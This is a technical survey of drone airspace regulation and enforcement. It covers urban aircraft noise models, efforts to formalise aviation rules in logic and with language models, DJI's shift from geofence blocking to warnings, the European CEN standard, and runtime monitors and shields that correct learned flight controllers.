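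The same traffic can also affect two cities very differently. Feng and Kang (2026), in *Low-altitude aircraft will reshape noise exposure across global cities*, modelled identical routes over a four-square-kilometre district in each of ten cities. They used a delivery drone and a passenger air taxi, at two traffic levels, and expressed noise as the day-evening-night level, a 24-hour average that counts evening and night noise more heavily.

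With the busier air-taxi traffic, the aircraft alone produced at least 55 dB over about 12.5 percent of the outdoor area in both Tokyo and Santiago. But total noise, including roads, rose by more than 3 dB over 5.5 percent of the area in Santiago and only 0.2 percent in Tokyo, because Tokyo's roads were already loud. Some courtyards in London and New York became more than 20 dB louder because the surrounding buildings block road noise but not noise from overhead. Delivery drones had much less effect. Even in the busier case, they raised total noise by more than 3 dB over at most 1.3 percent of the area, in London.

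These simulations suggest that the effect of a noise rule depends heavily on its wording. A limit on the aircraft's own noise would treat Tokyo and Santiago almost alike, while a limit on the increase over existing noise would restrict flights mainly in Santiago. A fixed distance between routes and homes would also protect cities unequally, because the increase was noticeable no more than 75 metres from the route in Tokyo but up to 360 metres away in New York. Feng and Kang also found that noise on tall façades often peaked near the aircraft's height of 100 metres, where a microphone at street level would miss it.

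### Planning and learning routes under noise limits

Someone who can see all the traffic can enforce a shared noise limit. Park, Elfar and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Learning-Enabled Noise-Aware Motion Planning for Urban Air Mobility*, give this job to a central traffic manager. They simulated Airbus's Vahana, an electric air taxi much larger than a parcel drone. Each protected place has a listening point, limits on the momentary and average noise levels, and a time window for the average. The planner, a version of the random-branching search RRT, discards any branch that would exceed a limit at any listening point.

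The manager approves flights in the order of the requests, and each later flight gets what remains of the noise budget. Since decibels are logarithmic, the planner subtracts energies:

remaining level = 10 log₁₀(10^(limit/10) − 10^(used/10))

In the example above, ten flights have produced about 44 dB of the 45 dB allowed for the hour, which leaves room for about 36 dB. An eleventh flight fits because it adds about 34 dB. That leaves about 30 dB, so a twelfth flight would have to be about 4 dB quieter than the others, perhaps by flying higher. Park and colleagues saw this effect in a simulation with three aircraft, where the later ones tended to take longer and higher routes. For a single aircraft, the trip took 60 seconds when the average level was limited to 43 dB, 65 seconds at 30 dB and 90 seconds at 20 dB.

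The planner must predict noise quickly, but simulating the airflow around a Vahana takes one to four days per run. Park and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on simulated flights and calculated an upper bound on its error of about 5 to 8 dB, depending on the listener's direction. The planner lowers every limit by this bound. Lowering a limit by 7 dB cuts the permitted sound energy to about a fifth, so the planner would approve only about a fifth as many equally loud flights. The bound also covers only the difference between the network and the simulation. If the simulation is inaccurate for a real street, a plan that satisfies every constraint could still break the noise limit.

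Murthy and colleagues put noise into the reward of a reinforcement-learning policy instead. They simulated 136 aircraft over South Austin, Texas, each choosing among five heights from 1,000 to 3,000 feet. The reward weighted a noise term against a term for keeping aircraft at different heights. When the noise term had 70 percent of the weight or more, all the aircraft flew at the highest level. This was quieter on the ground but caused more losses of separation, in which two aircraft come within 150 metres of each other.

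The reward is higher for quieter flight, but it has no threshold corresponding to a legal hourly limit. The policy's inputs are the aircraft's own height and last action and the heights, distances and last actions of its neighbours. They don't include the noise a neighbourhood has already received, so the policy couldn't keep within an hourly limit even if the designers added one to the reward. Counting breaches separately from the reward during training would have the same problem unless the policy also received the running total of noise.

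### Attempts to formalise the rules of the air

Researchers have also tried to formalise aviation rules written for pilots. Sogokon and colleagues describe an early attempt by Webster and colleagues, who translated three rules from the British Rules of the Air, a document of some 15,000 words, into temporal logic. Under these rules, two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right if they are in danger of colliding, an aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise, and an aircraft must not taxi at an aerodrome without permission.

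Webster and colleagues then used a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified model of a system can reach and checks whether any of them breaks a rule. If the program finds no violations, the model obeys the formulas. Sogokon and colleagues point out that this result is not useful evidence about the real aircraft if the model is inaccurate or the formulas misstate the law.

Even these three rules can conflict. If two aircraft meet head-on near an aerodrome, the first rule requires a right turn and the second forbids one. A human pilot would turn right without much thought, but a formula needs an explicit exception to the left-turn rule for avoiding a collision. Otherwise, no action will satisfy both rules.

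Varanasi, Meng and colleagues translated ten safety rules of the Academy of Model Aeronautics, an American association of model-aircraft flyers, into a logic program (*Automating UAV Flight Readiness Approval using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming*, 2022). An operator answers yes-or-no questions before a flight, and the program lists any violations, explains them in English and suggests the smallest set of changes that would fix them. A check takes about 86 milliseconds.

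Answer set programming handles exceptions neatly, with rules of the form "violation if default and not exception". For example, flying a model that weighs more than 55 pounds is a violation unless the operator has a certificate from the association's programme for large aircraft. The "not" means that the program can't prove the exception, so if it has no record of a certificate, it assumes there isn't one. This assumption is cautious for permits but dangerous for closures. If a rule allows entry when a zone is "not closed", the program will allow a drone to enter a closed zone if the drone never received the closure notice.

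The published program also shows how easily a rule can be mistranslated without causing an error message. One of the association's rules bans flying within 25 feet (7.6 metres) of people, except during take-off and landing or where the competition rules provide otherwise. Either exception should be enough, but the program reports a violation unless both apply, so it would flag an ordinary landing near a bystander.

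### ProMis: the probability that a place is legal

The programs above treat every fact as true or false, but a drone's map and position are uncertain. ProMis, a system for planning drone missions, accounts for this uncertainty. For each point on a map, it calculates the probability that a drone there would satisfy a set of rules. Kohaut, Flade and colleagues introduced ProMis in *Mission Design for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles using Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2024) and extended it in *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025).

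It makes copies of the map, 50 in the published experiments, and randomly shifts the roads and buildings in each copy to imitate mapping errors. For every point, it then measures distances, such as the distance to the nearest road, in each copy. It enters the average and spread of these distances into a logic program as a bell curve. It represents whether a point lies over a park or a building as a single probability.

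One clause in the 2025 version defines when the drone is within the operator's sight. It gives fog a probability of 10 percent and clear weather 90 percent. The drone counts as in sight if any of these conditions holds:

- The weather is foggy and the drone is less than 50 metres from the operator.
- The weather is clear and the drone is less than 100 metres away.
- The weather is clear, the drone is over a bay, and it is less than 400 metres away.

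Suppose a point over land is about 95 metres from the operator, with a standard deviation of 5 metres. In fog, a drone there is almost certainly too far away to be in sight. In clear weather, the chance that the true distance is under 100 metres is 84 percent. The chance of clear weather is 90 percent, so the probability that the drone is in sight is 0.9 × 0.84, or about 76 percent. If the same point were over the bay, the probability would be 90 percent, because only the fog would matter.

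A final clause combines the parts, so that a point is legal if the drone has enough battery to return and is either in sight and lighter than 25 kilograms or in a permitted place, such as over a park or close to a main road.

Kohaut and colleagues wrote these rules by hand as illustrations, and they don't reproduce any country's law. The rules differ between their two papers, which shows how much freedom the writer of such rules has. In the 2024 version, the pilot can see the drone up to 500 metres away in clear weather, and a flight must be both in sight and in a permitted place. In the 2025 version, the distance is 100 metres and either condition is enough. The EU regulation gives no distance, because it defines being in sight by whether the pilot can see the drone.

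The probabilities apply to single points, but a flight passes through many. If a route has 100 points that are each 99 percent likely to be legal, the whole route could be close to 99 percent likely to be legal if a single shift of the map would affect all the points together. If the errors were independent, the probability would be only 37 percent. The map of probabilities doesn't distinguish these cases. It also doesn't set a minimum acceptable probability, because a law that forbids entering a zone has no clause allowing a 5 percent chance of entering it. The same research group has since used rules of this kind in the Constitutional Controller, which steers a drone while allowing for doubt about its own behaviour.

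### Language models as translators

Few drone operators can write logic programs, so Kohaut and colleagues tried having a language model, DeepSeek, write them. They gave it an example program, instructions on which terms to use, and a description in ordinary English of a mission, such as one in New York's Central Park. ProMis then calculated the map from the program DeepSeek wrote.

If the model makes a syntax error, the program won't run, and the error message can go back to the model for correction. A mistake in meaning is harder to catch. Swapping "and" for "or" gives a valid program for a different rule, as happened when people translated the 25-foot rule above. Kohaut and colleagues demonstrated the method with examples but didn't measure how often the translations were right.

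Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) surveyed similar work on self-driving cars in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*. They warn that language models may invent rules or misread exceptions. They describe a safer method, in which legal experts write the rules in a restricted form of English and an ordinary program converts them into temporal logic. The conversion gives the same result every time, so a lawyer can check the English and an engineer can check the converter. NASA's FRET tool works in a similar way. Language models have improved a great deal since that survey and should make fewer mistakes, but somebody still has to decide whether a model's reading of an ambiguous rule is right.

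Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi (2026) built a language-model assistant for the risk assessments that EASA's rules require for riskier flights, described in *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance*. The assistant searches the official text, answers only from the passages it finds and cites them. They divided the core rules into passages by hand, because automatic splitting can separate a requirement from its conditions. The assistant helps people prepare and review applications, but by design it cannot approve a flight.

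### Can aviation law be written as formulas?

Some aviation rules are hard to encode because their wording is vague. The FAA bans careless or reckless operation, and the model-aircraft association has a similar rule. Varanasi and colleagues encoded "careless or reckless" as having a history of violations, so their program checks the pilot's record rather than how the pilot is flying. It would not flag a first-time flyer who dives at a crowd, and it would classify every flight by a careful pilot with an old violation as reckless.

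A formula can also express the purpose of a duty without expressing the duty. American rules require anyone operating an aircraft to watch for other aircraft and avoid them. Sogokon and colleagues note that engineers can readily formalise the purpose, that aircraft never collide. But a drone that never looks for other aircraft and happens to meet none satisfies that formula, even though its operator has neglected the duty. The researchers add that rules which refer to the abilities of a pilot of a certain skill level can't currently be formalised.

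Other rules can be checked only by comparing a flight with other possible flights. The FAA's proposed restrictions around critical sites would let many operators cross if they took the shortest practicable time. Sogokon and colleagues explain that a single flight record can't show whether a route was the shortest, because that depends on all the other possible routes. Ordinary temporal logic applies to one flight at a time, so it can't express the condition directly. An authority could set a fixed limit instead, such as 40 seconds, but that would change the rule.

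Exceptions and waivers make the rules harder to formalise. Nobody can list in advance every situation that Part 107's emergency exception would cover, or what each would require. An FAA waiver lifts particular rules for one operator under written conditions, so each new waiver is another text to translate. Sogokon and colleagues conclude that fully formalising the Rules of the Air would not be feasible in practice.

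Against this, work on road traffic suggests that a careful method can get much further than three rules. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, translated German rules for dual carriageways in three steps. They split each rule into a premise, which describes when it applies, and a conclusion, which describes what the driver must do. They then listed the exceptions and added "and not this exception" to the premise for each one. Finally, they broke both parts down into terms that a computer can evaluate. For the slow zone, an emergency exception would give

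always (if *s* < 0 and there is no emergency, then *v* ≤ 5)

The structure is simple, and the difficulty is now confined to one term, "emergency", which someone has to define.

Courts sometimes define a vague legal term. German law allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed, and Esterle and colleagues found that courts had set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 kilometres per hour. They found no figure for cars, so they used the same one. Manas and colleagues describe other methods, such as deriving a threshold from recordings of how people normally drive. These methods are harder to apply to drones. Part 107 dates only from 2016, so courts have had less time to interpret it, and the normal behaviour of human pilots may be a poor guide for a drone that flies itself.

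Exceptions can be written as a separate layer of rules. Manas and colleagues describe a system that forbids crossing a solid line except to pass a stalled vehicle "with caution". A monitor can then record whether a violation had a legal justification, which helps investigators. However, "with caution" is as vague as the wording it was meant to clarify.

For rules that conflict, researchers have proposed rulebooks, which rank rules by importance. A planner first reduces violations of the highest-ranked rule as far as possible, then those of the next, and so on. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* uses this kind of ordering. Suppose a drone beside a no-fly zone meets a helicopter, and keeping clear of aircraft ranks above staying out of zones:

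| Manoeuvre | Shortfall in distance from the helicopter | Distance into the zone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold course | 40 m | 0 m |
| Small turn | 5 m | 10 m |
| Sharp turn | 0 m | 60 m |
| Very sharp turn | 0 m | 90 m |

The planner chooses the sharp turn. It would do so even if the small turn fell only 10 centimetres short of the required distance from the helicopter, because under a strict ranking any shortfall in that distance is worse than any incursion into the zone, however deep. Some people would consider that too rigid. Part 107 also doesn't provide a complete ranking, so at least part of it has to come from elsewhere.

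Formalising a law can expose a conflict that lawmakers overlooked. Esterle and colleagues found that two German traffic rules contradict each other where a lane ends. One gives traffic on the main carriageway the right of way, and the other requires drivers to let merging cars in alternately. The law doesn't make either rule an exception to the other. Esterle and colleagues recommended that lawmakers clarify this, which would help human drivers too.

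The objections are convincing against turning all of aviation law into formulas, but much weaker against formalising the rules a drone's software most needs. Height limits, speed limits, zone boundaries and times already contain numbers, and the slow-zone formula preserves almost all of the original rule. A formula for a vague duty records one interpretation, which others can read and criticise. It doesn't bind a court unless a legislator or regulator adopts it, so an operator whose drone satisfied an engineer's definition of "careful" could still face a penalty for careless flying.

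## Whether the pilot or the aircraft should enforce a zone

A drone that can measure its distance to a no-fly zone can either warn its pilot as it nears the boundary or stop by itself. Manufacturers, regulators and pilots have argued for more than ten years over which it should do, mostly assuming a human pilot.

Supporters of warnings point out that the law holds the operator responsible for the flight. They want the aircraft to inform the pilot and then obey, because the pilot may hold a permit or be responding to an emergency that the software has no record of. Supporters of blocking want the aircraft to refuse to enter, because some pilots enter zones through ignorance or carelessness, and someone who never checked the map may also dismiss an alert.

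Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill in 2015 to have geofencing "mandated in every drone sold in America", after drones had flown close to airliners at New York's Kennedy Airport on three days in a row. Leswing (2015) reported in *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* that the bill had stalled and that manufacturers seemed willing to deal with the problem themselves.

### DJI's geofence from 2013 to 2025

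The most important manufacturer was DJI, a Chinese company with 90 percent of the world's consumer drone market, according to one estimate in Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*. DJI voluntarily built no-fly zones into its drones in 2013, when there were few rules for small drones. In January 2015, one of its drones crashed on the White House grounds. Two days later, Kedmey (2015) reported that DJI would issue a mandatory update to disable its drones within 15.5 miles (25 kilometres) of downtown Washington and keep them away from more than 10,000 airports.

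The Washington circle alone covered almost 2,000 square kilometres, and some people inside such zones had good reasons to fly. Leswing gives the example of an airline that wants to inspect its own planes by drone. The system DJI announced in November 2015 still blocked flights in these zones by default, but users with a verified account could unlock some of them themselves. Verification required a phone number and a credit card. DJI also added temporary restrictions, such as those over forest fires.

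Under this system, a DJI drone would not take off inside a restricted zone. If it reached the edge of one in flight, it slowed down and hovered. If it got inside anyway, it landed automatically, and the pilot could steer it only horizontally on the way down.

In January 2024, DJI began replacing the blocks with warnings in the UK and in EU countries such as Belgium, Germany and France, where zone maps met the technical standards. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June. DJI made the same change in the United States on 13 January 2025, where "restricted zones" became "enhanced warning zones". The app now shows an alert that the pilot can dismiss and keep flying.

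### The argument over the change

DJI (2025) said it was placing "control back in the hands of the drone operators", who bear the final responsibility. In a second post that week, DJI called the geofence an educational tool never meant for enforcement. That description does not fit well with software that kept some drones on the ground and forced others to land. But DJI was right that regulators had not made geofencing compulsory in more than a decade. They had preferred training, automated approvals and Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast its identity. The FAA confirmed to Hunterbrook Media that it does not require manufacturers to include geofencing.

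DJI's practical complaints were more persuasive. A pilot near an airport could get instant approval through LAANC but then had to apply to DJI and wait for a manual review. DJI said these delays were worst for public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. It had also based its airport zones on an international standard that did not always match the FAA's data, so pilots could see two different maps of the same airspace.

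On 9 January, four days before DJI removed its American geofence, a DJI Mini flying illegally over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles hit a Canadian firefighting aircraft and damaged its wing. The collision grounded the aircraft, according to C-UAS Hub, a site about counter-drone technology. Critics of the removal pointed to the accident, and Hunterbrook Media presented it as an example of what drones without a geofence can do, although the geofence was still in place. Hunterbrook Media also quoted a likely explanation, that a drone needs an internet connection before the flight to receive a new restriction. If this drone had missed the update, the accident is evidence that a geofence with old data can fail, but only weak evidence about the effect of removing one.

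In Commercial UAV News, a former member of a counter-drone team made a better case for blocking. The writer recalled dozens of occasions when the team detected a DJI drone being switched off and on in restricted airspace, evidently because the pilot was trying to find out why the motors would not start. The delay gave police time to find the pilot and explain the rules before the drone took off. The writer agreed with DJI that pilots are responsible and noted that they could get past the block with an unlock code or a hack, but expected more incidents once pilots no longer needed those extra steps. The writer also doubted that Remote ID could replace the block, partly because many older drones probably don't comply with it.

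Neither side published the figures that would settle this. DJI said the European change had brought "no evidence of increased risk" but gave no incident counts. Reported drone sightings closed airports in Munich, Copenhagen and Oslo in late 2025, but those closures are poor evidence too. As DroneXL (2026) noted, many of the sightings turned out to be planes or stars, and a hostile operator would have got round a geofence anyway. The account in Commercial UAV News suggests that blocking works mainly on people who don't know they are breaking a rule.

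### Required warnings and optional blocking in Europe

As the table of drone classes showed, the EU requires geo-awareness for C1 to C3 but lets manufacturers choose whether to add automatic prevention. In January 2026, the European standards body CEN approved EN 4709-003:2026, Part 003 of its *Aerospace series*, which sets detailed requirements for both functions. Manufacturers can follow it to show that a drone complies with EU law.

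CEN requires the geo-awareness function to warn the pilot of a potential breach of a zone's side boundaries or height limits, for example with a sound, light, message or vibration. Where zones overlap, the function must apply the most restrictive condition. The manufacturer decides how early the alert comes, but must include a margin.

A tester checks the alert by flying the drone towards a boundary at full speed, both head-on and at an angle of less than 5 degrees, three times each. After the alert, the tester must normally wait at least three seconds before acting, to allow for the time a pilot needs to think and react. At 15 metres per second, a drone covers 45 metres in that time. If it then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs another 22.5 metres to stop, so the alert has to come almost 68 metres from the boundary, even with perfect position data. An automatic system that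 braked at once would need only 22.5 metres.

CEN defines geofencing as a function that prevents entry into a zone with a suitable manoeuvre and without pilot action. A manufacturer that offers geofencing must still provide the warnings. If the pilot can switch geofencing off, the manufacturer must test the warnings with it on and off. The manoeuvre must also interact smoothly with the flight control system because, according to CEN's 2020 draft, an automatic manoeuvre must not make the flight less safe.

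The CEN standard relies on the pilot in several places. It sets no reliability or availability requirement for geo-awareness, although the function must alert the pilot when it degrades or stops working. It also assumes that zone data will not need updating during a flight, so a drone could meet the standard and give no warning of a wildfire closure announced after take-off.

Permits also depend on the pilot. Under the 2020 draft, a pilot could silence the alarm for one zone by declaring a permit. The drone would record the declaration in its flight log and reset the alarm after the flight. In the final version, CEN made permit handling optional and noted that there was not yet a standard way to automate it.

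European regulators are considering giving the aircraft a larger role in enforcing zones. In its *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026), the European Commission said it would assess the technical conditions for geofencing that keeps compliant drones from accidentally entering sensitive areas. It also raised the possibility of requiring geo-awareness on all drones above 100 grams.

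EASA's draft rules would stop a drone with Remote ID from taking off until someone entered a valid operator number. DroneXL described this as moving enforcement from a police officer with a receiver to the drone's firmware. The draft is more flexible about height. Fred (2026) reported in *Réglementation européenne* that C4 drones, which currently have no built-in height limit, would get one, but that pilots could adjust height limits, even on C0 drones, where the limit is now fixed at 120 metres. The first changes could take effect in mid-2028.

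### A drone that no pilot steers

CEN defines a warning as an alert that requires an immediate response from the remote pilot. On the parcel flight described at the start, nobody is steering. The operator could send the alert to a supervisor, but a supervisor in charge of twenty drones may take far longer than three seconds to work out which one is in trouble. The operator is still legally responsible if the drone enters the prison's airspace, but that doesn't stop the drone at the boundary.

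The alert could go to the flight controller instead. An engineer can add a line to a hand-written controller that makes the drone brake whenever the alert is on. But in a learned controller, the alert would be only one more input, and it might have almost no effect on the network's output, just as the goal had almost no effect on Lee's first forest policy.

For a drone without a pilot, the rule has to become a constraint on the software. For example, the signed distance to the zone must stay above the buffer whatever the network commands. The operator's work shifts to before take-off, and consists of loading current zone data, choosing a route that avoids the zones, and making sure that something on board enforces the constraint.

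DJI's old geofence would not have been enough either, because it also needed a pilot. At a boundary, the drone hovered until somebody flew it away, and when it landed inside a zone, somebody had to steer it clear of people and water. Without a pilot, the drone would hover until its battery ran low and then land wherever it was. Its designers would have to add a next step, such as turning back or flying to a known landing site.

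The approximations that CEN allows also become riskier on autonomous flights. If a drone cannot measure its height above the ground, its geo-awareness function may use the height above the take-off point, as long as the manufacturer's instructions explain the difference. The drone that took off from a 100-metre hill in the earlier example could fly into a zone that begins 120 metres above the plain without any alert, because the software would place it 100 metres too low. CEN leaves the pilot responsible for noticing the error. An autonomous drone needs a terrain map or a sensor that measures its true height.

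### When refusing to enter is the wrong choice

A constraint with no exceptions would be simple to write and check, but it would sometimes block flights that should be allowed. A fire service may need to fly its own drones over a wildfire where everyone else is barred from flying. Commercial operators with permits also need exceptions. A human pilot can declare a permit by pressing a button, but an autonomous drone needs the permit as data that names the aircraft, the zone and the hours, in a form the software can check for forgery.

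Errors in zone data do more harm when the system blocks flights than when it only warns the pilot. If a map shows a zone that doesn't exist, a pilot who gets a warning can check the official source and carry on, but a blocked drone can't make the flight. If a real zone is missing from the map, neither system reacts, and pilots who have come to rely on blocking may take the lack of a block as permission. Blocking may still be the better choice for an autonomous drone, which can't detect that a map looks wrong, provided a person on the ground can correct the data.

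The hardest case is a drone that has to land. Suppose the parcel drone loses part of its battery while flying round the prison and can only fly another 600 metres. The nearest clear landing site outside the zone is 900 metres away, but there is an empty car park inside the zone 200 metres away. If the drone is never allowed to enter the zone, it will come down short of the landing site, perhaps on a busy street. Most people would prefer it to land in the car park, even though that might be a breach.

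A zone can also become active around a drone already in flight. The constraint must therefore forbid entry but allow exit, because a rule against all movement inside the zone would trap the drone there. For closures already in the loaded data, CEN requires an alert early enough for the drone to leave or land safely before the zone becomes active.

These cases justify an override, but an override can weaken the rule. If a low battery is enough to open a zone, a route planner that always sends the drone out with too little charge will trigger the override on every windy day. A designer can reduce this risk by requiring an energy reserve before take-off, defining the emergency by measured quantities, and logging every override for review.

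Who can trigger the override matters even more when the controller is learned. DJI let pilots authorise themselves, and a pilot who did so could expect to be held responsible. If a policy in training could unlock zones in the same way without losing reward, training would favour unlocking whenever flying through a zone helped the policy reach its goal. The permission therefore has to come from outside the policy, either from a person or from separate software that applies fixed conditions.

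## Correcting a learned controller's commands in flight

A runtime shield can enforce a zone on an autonomous drone by correcting the learned controller's commands before they reach the rest of the aircraft. Engineers also call this a safety filter or, in aviation, runtime assurance.

### Why the network can stay opaque

People who favour shields argue that nobody needs to understand the network as long as a small module that people can check has final control over the drone's commands. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, start from the idea that flying a whole route is far harder than predicting whether the drone is about to leave its permitted volume. A module that does only the easier task can be short and simple, so engineers can test it thoroughly or prove it correct, even if the network beside it has 18 million parameters.

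Evidence about a shield also stays valid longer than evidence about a learned controller. If a delivery company retrains its network to save battery, its test results for the old network no longer apply. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* that their shield's guarantee doesn't depend on how the learning algorithm works inside, so the company could keep both the shield and the proof.

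The alternative is to verify everything on board. In *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight*, Dutle, Titolo and colleagues (2020) judged that formal verification gives the highest assurance available but was not yet practical for an entire autonomous flight system, and that machine learning made verification harder.

The argument holds only if the shield has the rule in numbers, an estimate of the drone's position, a model of how the drone moves, and at least one action that always keeps the drone within the rule. Delay, wind and position errors can make the shield fail. It also can't enforce a rule without the relevant data. An hourly noise limit, for example, requires a record of other companies' flights.

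### Monitors that detect a breach

The simplest module is a monitor that only detects breaches. An engineer could write one by hand, but a mistake in it might stay hidden until the monitor was needed. NASA's Copilot and RTLola, a language developed in Germany, instead generate the monitor from a formal specification.

A stream-based monitor treats a flight as a set of streams, which are sequences of values over time. In *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) build an RTLola monitor that warns a drone about an obstacle. The input streams carry the drone's latitude and longitude. An equation turns these into an output stream, the distance to the obstacle. A trigger raises the alarm when the distance is below a threshold and the drone isn't moving away. Since the equations look back only one value, the monitor stores only one old distance, and engineers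 know before the flight how much memory it needs.

Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020), in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, wrote a geofence monitor for the superARTIS, a large unmanned helicopter that belongs to the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Whenever a new position arrives, the monitor does the following for each edge of the fence:

1. It draws a line from the previous position to the new one.
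2. It calculates where this line meets the line through the fence edge.
3. It checks whether the meeting point lies between the two positions and also between the edge's two corners.
4. If so, it raises an alarm that names the edge.

This method can catch a drone that cuts a corner of a zone between two readings, which a test of single positions would miss.

The monitor runs on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, so it shares no processor or memory with the flight software. It checks twelve edges of the fence in parallel, using less than 600 bytes of memory and about 1.9 watts at peak. When Baumeister and colleagues replayed the log of a past mission, the monitor detected all twelve fence crossings. Some may have been errors in the position estimate, so the researchers also wrote monitors that check the sensors. In one test, people pushed an aircraft across an enclosed yard, where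 walls reflect satellite signals. The monitors raised 113 alarms about the GPS receiver alone and another 36 because its readings didn't match those from the motion sensors.

A generated monitor reproduces any mistakes in its specification. The printed geofence specification describes the drone's path by giving longitude as a function of latitude, which is impossible for a step due east or west. For such a step, it uses the drone's new latitude as the point where the path meets the fence, then requires that point to lie strictly between the old and new latitudes. This condition can never be true, so a drone flying exactly east could cross the fence without setting off the alarm. Noise in the position readings makes this unlikely, but the compiler cannot check whether the specification matches what its author intended.

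Copilot produces monitors as C code. Dutle and colleagues describe how NASA planned to generate these monitors from written requirements. An engineer writes a requirement in the restricted English of the FRET tool, for example that the drone must stay at least 250 feet to the side of another aircraft or 50 feet above or below it. FRET translates the requirement into temporal logic, and other tools translate that into a Copilot specification and then into C. At every time step, the C code reads the latest sensor values, calls an alarm function if a trigger is true, and stores the values needed for later steps.

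Translating the specification into C can also introduce errors. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) built a tool that proves, for each monitor, that the C code raises the same alarms as the specification for all inputs. While testing the tool, they found several bugs in Copilot. In one, the C code gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0. The proof covers only the translation, so it would not have caught the problem with the eastbound drone, where the specification is wrong.

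Specifications seem to need little revision in industrial use. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), a report on RTLola monitors for electric aircraft built by the German company Volocopter, found that the specifications stayed stable throughout development, while engineers repeatedly had to adapt the monitor to changing hardware and software.

However, a monitor cannot stop a drone by itself. In the NASA design, it alerts an operator, who is supposed to return the aircraft to a safe state. On a drone without a pilot, the alarm has to trigger a manoeuvre automatically while the drone still has room to stop.

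### Allowing only actions that keep a safe future open

Alshiekh and colleagues work out in advance which actions are safe in each situation. Their method has four steps:

1. Write the rule as an automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows that show what can happen next. Breaking the rule leads to an error state.
2. Build a coarse model of the drone that lists, for each state and action, every state that might follow. The model can be crude, but it must not leave out anything the drone could really do.
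3. Combine the two and work backwards. Remove every state that breaks the rule, then every state in which all the available actions might lead to a removed state, and repeat until nothing changes.
4. In flight, allow only actions that are certain to lead to one of the remaining states.

The third step amounts to solving a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move.

Suppose a drone is flying straight at a fence. The model divides the distance into 5-metre cells and the speed into steps of 5 metres per second. Each second, the drone can slow down by one step, hold its speed or speed up by one step. To be cautious, the model assumes that the drone covers the whole second at the higher of its old and new speeds. Stopping from 20 metres per second then takes 20 + 15 + 10 + 5 = 50 metres. Holding the speed for one second first takes another 20 metres. Speeding up uses 25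 metres, and stopping from the new speed takes 75. At 20 metres per second, the shield therefore allows these actions:

| Distance to the fence | Actions allowed |
| --- | --- |
| 100 m or more | speed up, hold, slow down |
| 70 to 95 m | hold, slow down |
| 50 to 65 m | slow down |
| under 50 m | none is certain to work |

If the model is right, a drone that starts in a safe state never reaches the last row, because the shield blocks every action that could lead there. A drone that brakes smoothly at 5 metres per second squared needs only 40 metres to stop, so it loses 10 metres of usable airspace because the model is coarse.

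The shield can give the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from, or it can replace the policy's choice if it is unsafe. Replacement also works with a policy that can't be altered. If the policy ranks several actions, the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested the method in simulations of a robot on a grid, a car driving round a block, a submarine video game and a water tank. Computing the shield for the car took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed, while the car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. All of these tasks are much easier than flying a drone through a city.

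The number of states is the main obstacle for drones. With 100 cells and nine speeds along each of three axes, the model would have 729 million states, before counting tilt, wind or other aircraft. The guarantee also applies only while the drone stays within the behavior the model describes. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that someone has to supply an approximate model, because a shield cannot identify unsafe actions without one.

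### Switching to a backup manoeuvre

A designer can avoid listing all these states by keeping one trusted manoeuvre ready. In the Simplex architecture, which software engineers developed in the 1990s, a complex controller flies the drone, and a switch transfers control to a simple backup while the backup can still keep the drone safe. ASTM, an American standards body, has a standard for such designs.

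NASA's Safeguard applies the idea to small drones. Young, Dill and colleagues describe it in *SAFEGUARD* as a unit that doesn't rely on the drone's autopilot. It has its own satellite receiver and a second source of position data, which in the prototype was a network of radio transmitters on the ground. It checks whether the drone is inside a polygon in two ways, by ray crossing and by counting how many times the boundary winds around the drone. The developers verified these algorithms with the proof checker PVS.

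Safeguard draws three boundaries for each no-fly zone. The hard boundary is the edge of the zone. The terminate boundary lies outside it, at the greatest distance the drone could travel after a shutdown. The warning boundary lies farther out, at a multiple of that distance that the operator can adjust.

The two outer boundaries move as the drone's speed changes. A drone whose motors stop 30 metres above the ground falls for about 2.5 seconds. Ignoring air resistance and wind, it travels 5 metres forwards in that time if it was flying at 2 metres per second, and 20 metres if it was flying at 8. If its motors stopped at a height of 120 metres while it was flying at 20 metres per second, it would travel about 100 metres forwards.

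At the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot, which can still stop or turn. At the terminate boundary, it signals a separate mechanism that can cut the power or open a parachute, so the shutdown works even if the autopilot has failed. NASA describes a sequence in which the drone first stops and looks for another route, then makes an emergency landing, and loses power only if all else fails.

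The researchers flew an eight-rotor drone above the streets of NASA's Langley Research Center. In one series of flights, the drone crossed a boundary many times while Safeguard only recorded its signals. Safeguard produced no false alarms and missed no crossings. In another test, the drone flew at 8 metres per second towards a no-fly zone above a road junction. Safeguard issued a warning, and the drone stopped and backed away. The autopilot tried the same route twice more, and the same thing happened, though the drone got closer each time because it was flying more slowly.

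The researchers also simulated a failed autopilot that did not respond to the warnings. The drone flew on to the terminate boundary, where Safeguard made it land before it could enter the zone. This test is the most relevant to learned controllers, because a network that had learned not to respond to its alert input would behave the same way. Many of the flights used a forced landing instead of a power cut to avoid wrecking the drones.

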